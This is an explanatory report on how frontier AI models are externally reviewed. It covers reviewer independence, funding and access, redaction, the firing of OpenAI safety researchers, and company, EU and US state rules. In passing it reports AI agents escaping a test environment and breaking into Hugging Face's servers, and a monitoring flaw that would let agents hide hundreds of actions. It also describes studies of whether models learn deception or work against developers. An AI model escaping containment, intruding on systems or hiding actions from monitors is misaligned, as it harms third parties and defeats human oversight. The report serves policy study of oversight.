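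Requiring companies to answer every reviewer comment could make reports blander, because the quickest answer is often to soften or narrow a claim. But it would also stop companies from quietly ignoring criticism. OpenAI did not adopt 11 gpt-oss recommendations and published its reasons for only three of them. A useful answer would state whether the company had found new evidence, corrected a mistake, or only changed the wording.

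In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Lane and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that structured ways of sharing information can make group decisions more reliable and less biased. Yet in their own experiment, which closely resembled one Delphi round, anonymous reviewers scored alone, saw a range of other scores, and could then revise. Many of them followed the scores they were shown, which the researchers had invented.

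Anonymity spares reviewers the embarrassment of contradicting a colleague, but they may still assume that several experts who disagree with them know something they don't. A Delphi organiser can reduce this problem by passing on the experts' reasons along with their numbers. For example, a reviewer who learns that the scoring program counted refusals as wrong answers can check this in the transcripts, which they couldn't do if they knew only that the others chose "1–3".

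## Do pay, access and publication approval change what reviewers say?

Even a reviewer who isn't influenced by colleagues or the draft may depend on the company for a fee, access to its next model, or permission to publish. Nobody has run a trial of how this dependence affects AI reviewers. The best evidence on paid inspectors comes from a field experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

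### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have outside auditors visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

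Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new audit rules for two years. These plants could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

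The researchers also had the colleges take readings at a sample of plants audited under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. If auditors never invented a violation, these figures imply that about 34% of "within the limit" reports were false under the old rules and about 8% under the new ones.

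Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the rules and not from choosing better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the fall. They risked the most from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it. Limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

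Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that paying auditors from a central pool would achieve much by itself, because plants could still look for a lenient auditor.

### What carries over to AI

The 80% figure does not apply to AI reviewers, because many of Gujarat's auditors were making up numbers and there is no sign that METR, SecureBio or Apollo Research do anything similar. If depending on a company affects their work, it more likely changes what they emphasize, which questions they press and what they leave out. Such effects would be smaller than in Gujarat and much harder to detect.

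Random assignment would also be difficult for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all qualified to do the same job. Only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and they specialise, so choosing at random between virologists and hackers would make no sense. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. For AI, an outside body could make one qualified group responsible for each topic for several years, and the company could not replace it during that time.

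Having few reviewers may encourage accuracy. Duflo and colleagues note that a good reputation is worth more to auditors in a concentrated market, which gives them a reason to be accurate even when the client pays. But they add that recent American history shows this incentive is not enough without oversight.

A second team can rerun a virology test or count refusals again, but it cannot remeasure the chance of a catastrophe. An accuracy bonus based on repeat measurements would reward reviewers only for the parts of an assessment that someone can check, and might draw their effort away from the argument as a whole.

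The same firms reported differently under different rules, which is the result most relevant to AI. A reviewer's honesty is therefore a poor guarantee of accurate reporting when the company can choose a different reviewer next time.

### Who pays the reviewers

METR is funded by donations and, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But its work depends on access to their models, which a company can withhold next time. Other evaluators take payment. Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised OpenAI's 2025 policy, reports that OpenAI gives assessors either money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to favourable results. Such a rule prevents direct payment for a good result, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to please the developer.

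Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators, argues that access can work the same way. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1, a standard the evaluators wrote for themselves, cannot stop the hope of future access from shaping a current evaluation. He also says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces how staff and charitable money connect many evaluators with the AI industry and effective altruism.

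These connections give evaluators reasons to be lenient, but neither of his posts shows that any of them changed a finding. The best evidence that future access matters comes from METR and Redwood Research. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let researchers from the two nonprofits investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

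They were concerned partly that the public would learn less if companies stopped inviting investigators. That concern could still affect the wording in the same way as wanting more work would. Donations don't remove this pressure, because it comes from the need for access.

### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as a partner for embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

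Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and is also its commercial partner, so Accenture could lose more than an evaluation contract by publishing a harsh report. But Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which a small evaluator may not be, and it can hire on a scale that nonprofits can't match. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and told AFP that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds.

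An open letter published the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. At a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds. The letter also asks companies to bring in several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. More than 100 people initially signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200.

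Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business, depending on what counts as significant. The condition would also help those who wrote the letter, since it rules out many large consultancies that might compete with them. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations. Transluce's *Governance* page says that the nonprofit, which itself evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the forum. The condition may still be a good one, since an evaluator that also sells AI services has more to lose by offending the company.

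Anthropic addressed the demand for editorial control in October, though in answer to questions from Reuters and not to the letter itself. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. Faculty is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, so this right presumably covers its reports. If so, Anthropic can block reports by an evaluator it chose and pays. In Gujarat, even under the old rules, auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as to the plant.

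A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members. This resembles Gujarat's central pool, but if each company picked its own reviewer, reviewers known for leniency would still attract work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

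### What limited access hides

A reviewer with no financial ties can still reach the wrong answer if the company shows too little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time.

Testers who have too little time can easily miss rare abilities. If a model completes a dangerous step in 2% of attempts, testers who run 50 attempts have a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed. With 200 attempts, that chance falls below 2%. Testers often get little time. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

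Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send requests and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. On a multiple-choice question, they could use these probabilities to see how likely the model is to choose the right answer, without repeating the question many times. With white-box access, they have complete access and can also train the model further to remove its refusals and see what it could do without them.

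Poor access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The model might pass a hacking test because the solution was in its training data. A reviewer who knows nothing about that data and has no time to write a fresh test could report an ability that the model lacks.

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three access levels:

- **AL1** gives black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a minor update.
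- **AL2** gives grey-box access and substantial information, and might suit a model that is much more capable than the last.
- **AL3** gives white-box access and comprehensive information, and might suit a case where the release decision depends on the results.

More access also brings risks. A dishonest reviewer could misuse a version of the model that never refuses, and reviewers who work with several developers could carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as vetting people and limiting each reviewer's access to what the job requires.

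### How much a reader can rely on the result

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

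In January 2026, they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and considered the top two levels not yet feasible. An endorsement at AAL-1 holds only if the company gave the auditors correct information. A company can misinform auditors without lying, as Anthropic did when it gave METR a wrong answer about how it had trained Opus 4.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when one stops being true. This would suit conclusions that hold only while models remain weak, such as METR's in October. Several of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain from more demand for audits, but the levels also make the limits of those organisations' own work clearer.

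### Working inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes giving reviewers the same access as employees who study similar risks. A company that refused a request for information would have to give a reason. The reviewers would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive details but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable, and the reviewers would state whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body and, as the system matured, to the government.

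The Hugging Face investigation shows why continuous access might help. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. Reuters reports that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their report on less complete records.

Even with six days, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of them, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

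In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent assessors "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. These agreements provide less access than Altman promised. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the access includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. That is far more than black-box access, but Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessment team and can choose which OpenAI staff the team speaks to.

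Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says conversations with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

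The scope of the work also limits what the assessors can find. METR will examine a single large training run in its first assessment, and thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Even an excellent assessment could find nothing wrong when there is a serious problem outside its scope.

### Approval, redaction and silence

Reuters reported that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators, weeks after their chief executives had promised evaluators independence. Three days later, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

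Earlier agreements had given OpenAI more control. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). That summer, METR and Redwood Research also looked for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received 61 pages, but the public received only a summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything it redacted.

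| What the company can do | Example | What readers might never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Block the whole text | METR's posts on gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its March 2026 review for Anthropic | That an unfavourable review exists |
| Redact, while the reviewer cannot independently say so | METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring | Whether anything is missing |
| Redact, while the reviewer can say so | Apollo Research at OpenAI, and METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | The evidence behind a conclusion |
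| Comment on the draft but not block it | METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | That another company took part and withdrew |

Apollo Research's agreement also limits Apollo to publishing what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee said that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could check the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it may also keep out true statements that no records support.

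Transluce accepted a tighter limit, although it chairs the Forum, which wrote the open letter. According to thezvi, it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may have thought that some access was better than none. But if the Forum's chair cannot obtain full editorial control, smaller evaluators are unlikely to.

A reviewer can state in the published review how many passages the company removed, what kind of material they contained, and whether any conclusion changed. Readers still have to trust this account, but it is specific enough that a leaked draft or a former employee could later contradict it.

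Readers can infer almost nothing from the absence of a review. The company may have blocked it, the reviewer may have run out of time, or there may never have been one. Blocking just a few reviews can distort the public record, even if every published review is honest. Suppose outsiders complete ten reviews, seven favourable and three unfavourable, and companies block two of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see eight reviews, of which 88% are favourable instead of 70%.

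If every review were announced when it began, as METR could do for the Opus 4.6 report, readers would know that two were missing. They still wouldn't know what a reviewer had chosen to leave out of a published review. They know that METR and Redwood were cautious over Hugging Face only because the two organizations admitted it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

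Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really fired for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

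Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. The three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it (AP, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). They also feared that the dismissals had made their former colleagues less willing to speak openly.

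OpenAI disputes this account. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company told The Wall Street Journal that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a longer statement, in which OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to bringing in outside assessors.

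OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and not to describe the secrets afterwards. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, colleagues who don't know what the researchers were forbidden to share may hold back more than the rules require.

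Reviews would be less accurate if employees kept quiet about problems. In the earlier interview example, one in five employees would report a wrong answer, which gives ten random interviews an 89% chance of exposing it. If fear cut that share to one in twenty, the chance would fall to about 40%. The reviewers might not notice that employees were holding back, because someone who is afraid to mention a problem sounds much like someone who doesn't know of any.

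OpenAI's November terms might make staff more afraid to talk to assessors. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A clear written list of what staff may tell assessors would reduce that fear without revealing company secrets, and make any later dispute about a dismissal easier to judge.

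## How do companies, governments and scientific bodies organise review?

OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed was partly about what staff may tell an outside assessor. For most reviews of AI models, such questions are covered only in a private contract, but some companies, governments and scientific bodies have published their rules. The published rules differ mainly in who chooses the reviewers, what the reviewers see and when, who may edit their text, what is made public, and whether the author must answer objections.

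Review arrangements also differ in what outsiders examine. Among the AI rules described here, only Anthropic's require a developer to let independent experts criticise its conclusion about risk, and only in some circumstances. The others call for tests of the model, audits of safeguards, or just a statement of how much outsiders were involved.

### When Anthropic must seek a review

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers external review. Anthropic says it will work toward comprehensive public review of its risk reports, and calls this an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. A full review is compulsory only when a report meets two conditions:

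- The report covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.
- Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the report, so that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each determine that a report is significantly redacted. The company also shows the full text to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version left out too much.

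The redaction condition makes sense because any expert can criticise the argument if Anthropic publishes all its evidence. But an uninvited expert can't make Anthropic answer questions. METR exposed the mistake about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4 by asking for details, and even an unredacted draft would not have revealed it.

The capability condition is harder to defend. If Anthropic wrongly places a model below the threshold, that mistake removes the obligation to seek the review that might have caught it. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, the developers' tests flagged 150, including 90 false alarms, and wrongly cleared 40 dangerous models. If only flagged models went to review, reviewers could correct the false alarms but would never see those 40. Correcting the false alarms would make the verdicts more accurate overall and clear more models, but the 40 dangerous models would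 still be among those cleared.

The condition also does not cover other dangers. Even if Anthropic heavily redacted its report on a model that could help a beginner make a virus, review would be compulsory only if the model had also crossed the threshold for AI research.

A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To count as dramatic, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far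 slower without AI.

METR's November estimate is close to this threshold, so whether the next heavily redacted report needs an outside review could depend on which baseline is judged correct.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to require a public or private review of all or part of a report, even when neither condition applies. The Trust can also appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The members CNA names are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They would probably need advice on which part of a report to have reviewed, and the public might never hear of a private review.

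Anthropic has so far gone further than its policy requires. METR's reviews in the spring were about Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had placed below the threshold.

### Who may review Anthropic, and on what terms

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Anthropic added the approval requirement to its policy on 29 April 2026, two days after METR submitted its review of the section on automated research. The Trust therefore had no say under the written policy in choosing METR for that review.

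Reviewers must have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid. For example, Anthropic says a reviewing team's revenue, reputation and success should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. This is a weak condition, because a team that got 80% of its income from AI developers could meet it.

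The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter, but they leave gaps. Anthropic bars the reviewing organisation, the reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company. The individuals also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic, which it defines as family ties, romantic relationships and shared living arrangements. This definition does not cover old friends or former colleagues.

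Anthropic's rules let it withhold text from reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the text is sensitive. At least one reviewer must see each section, but Anthropic may divide the sections among several. A virologist could then review the biology while METR reviewed the risk of sabotage, but perhaps no outside reviewer would see how the sections fit together. In the August report, many of Anthropic's claims depended on its models lacking strong covert abilities, and a reviewer who had only one section might not notice how many of the claims relied on that assumption.

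Anthropic asks reviewers to publish a report on whether it supplied enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, and how it could reduce the risks further. They must also judge the redactions. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. METR had less freedom when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, because Anthropic could veto the whole text. That review began on 11 February 2026, about two weeks before risk reports became part of Anthropic's policy.

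Anthropic does not promise to respond to reviewers' comments. Each new risk report must discuss changes in safeguards since the last one and any missed safety goals, but it does not have to revisit reviewers' objections. If Anthropic had been required to do so, it might have restored the condition about other developers' use of Claude that METR found missing from the Opus 4.6 report.

About once a year, Anthropic also pays for a third-party compliance audit, which checks whether it followed its own main procedures. The auditor could confirm that the company published every report on time and got the Trust's approval for every reviewer, even if the conclusions of all the reports were wrong. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February version, calls the risk reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

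### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, makes outside opinion optional. Under the April 2025 version, the company's Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts about the evidence it receives. OpenAI also commits to arranging outside tests of capabilities or safeguards if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting this framework by August 2026.

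OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and describes the separate Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The Governance Framework lists consultation with external experts as a possible source for a risk assessment, along with literature reviews and market analyses. Listing consultation as an option is much weaker than requiring OpenAI to show experts the finished assessment.

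In September, OpenAI outlined something closer to full external review. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants outsiders to examine its safety cases for training, testing, internal use and release. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. Several assessors would divide the work according to their expertise.

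OpenAI would get time to fix problems before the assessors published, and could request redactions. The delay makes sense for a security hole, which an attacker could use as soon as a report described it. It is harder to justify for a weak argument, because the company could rewrite the argument before readers saw the criticism.

OpenAI's agreements with four assessors in November put part of this plan into practice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the time allowed for disclosure. The assessors' tasks vary:

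- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, as thezvi describes. They will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to work against their developers and that monitors could detect any reasoning behind such behaviour.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which amounts to a methodology review.
- Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though ITPro reports that it will also publish what it finds.
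- METR will examine alignment and monitoring, but Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

Apollo's task is the closest to a review of the assessment itself, because it starts from claims that OpenAI relies on. However, OpenAI approved the scope and could end or change the arrangement, which is a pilot.

The excerpts from older contracts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the assessor's own results, and even the terms of the agreement, as confidential. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research based on the public version of a model. An assessor could therefore repeat a test after the launch and publish the new result, but the exemption would not cover criticism of an internal draft, which has no public version.

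Only OpenAI's own bodies have a role in deciding whether its models may move from training to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage. The Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outside experts can influence the members of these bodies but have no vote in the decision.

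The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also leaves the decisions to internal councils. The company may involve outsiders where it considers this appropriate, and the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research were among those who tested Gemini 3 Pro that autumn. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had advised Google DeepMind to invest more in third-party tests for dangerous capabilities and to be more open about them.

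Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, outside experts join staff in imagining how somemight misuse a model, and they take part in some of the testing. Senior staff decide whether to release the model. Neither this framework nor Google DeepMind's 2025 version required outside review of the company's conclusions about risk. Both companies nevertheless gave METR access to their internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*, so a company may accept more outside scrutiny than its written policy requires.

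### The European code and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

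Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. Nor does it need them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

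The exception for similar models spares a developer from repeating months of work after a minor update. To use it, the developer must show that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant quick tests, and must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. But the developer runs those tests, and if they fail to draw out the new model's abilities, the outside testing that would have revealed the failure may be skipped. Anthropic's capability condition has the same weakness.

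The exception for a failed search matters because few organisations can do the work. A developer that offered unattractive terms might receive no suitable applications, so the European AI Office, which supervises these models, would need to check the terms as well as the length of the search.

The code's rules on publication are stricter than most companies' policies. Developers must include any available reports from external evaluators in the model report they send to the AI Office. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, subject to confidentiality. Developers must also explain why they chose their evaluators, or why they used none. The public may get only a summary of the model report.

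Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with few safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for such research. A developer can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. This limit protects unwelcome findings better than a contract that requires the company's written approval to publish.

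Independent evaluators test the model, but the code does not oblige the developer to let them judge how it concluded from the test scores that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives that reasoning in the model report, and it can question the developer, evaluate the model itself, and appoint independent experts to help. European law therefore comes closer to external review than the code's rule on evaluators does alone, but the reviewer is a regulator that may choose not to look closely.

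### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

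An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The final law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers some reason not to invent an endorsement. The law does less to discourage a true statement that misleads by implication, such as "outside experts reviewed our tests" when nobody asked the experts about the conclusion.

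New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law, SB 53. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, whose duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to disclose their approach to outside assessment but not to commission a review.

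Illinois legislators passed a bill that adds third-party audits of model safety to much the same oversight as California's, and in 2026 it was awaiting the governor's signature, according to CIO Dive. If auditors only check whether a developer followed its published framework, the developer could pass with a weak framework and a wrong assessment. Auditors who must also judge whether the evidence supports the assessment are doing external review, but they would need far more expertise.

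### The White House Accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members.

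The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, under which outsiders are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The controls include monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and making sure it does not break into computer systems.

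This audit of safeguards could catch mistakes that a reader of risk reports would miss. An auditor who checked every route to Anthropic's models would probably have noticed that the biological weapons filters were off for contractors. But the auditor would have had no clear reason to question Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, because the survey was evidence for a conclusion, not a safeguard.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

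| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and say how and when technical controls will follow |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check compliance with the accord |

These steps are in an awkward order. Companies must hire auditors up to a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The board committee may then meet before it has any audit findings, because the auditors have no deadline. The commitment on the board is also softer, because companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

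Each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not set up a common government-appointed auditor or agree on a single testing method. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that they plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and have stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. The companies under audit may therefore end up writing the standards. It makes sense to involve them because they know their systems best, but Gujarat's experience with auditors whom plants chose and paid is a reason not to leave the standards to them.

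The auditors report to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems. This is a stronger commitment than Anthropic makes to its external reviewers. However, the accord does not require anyone to publish the auditors' reports, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company fixed a problem or decided it was unimportant.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models themselves. Developers give them access by voluntary agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to models before and after release.

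Later that year the two institutes published joint accounts of their tests on OpenAI's o1 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared each model with earlier ones on tasks in biology, cybersecurity and software development. The institutes reported how the models performed but did not say whether they agreed with the developers' conclusions about risk.

Unlike a private evaluator, a government body doesn't need the developer's money, can use classified knowledge about weapons and attackers, and would be awkward for a company to drop after a harsh result. But neither institute can block a release or compel a developer to hand over a model under these agreements. Both also depend on ministers and officials who may want good relations with the industry or a reputation for toughness.

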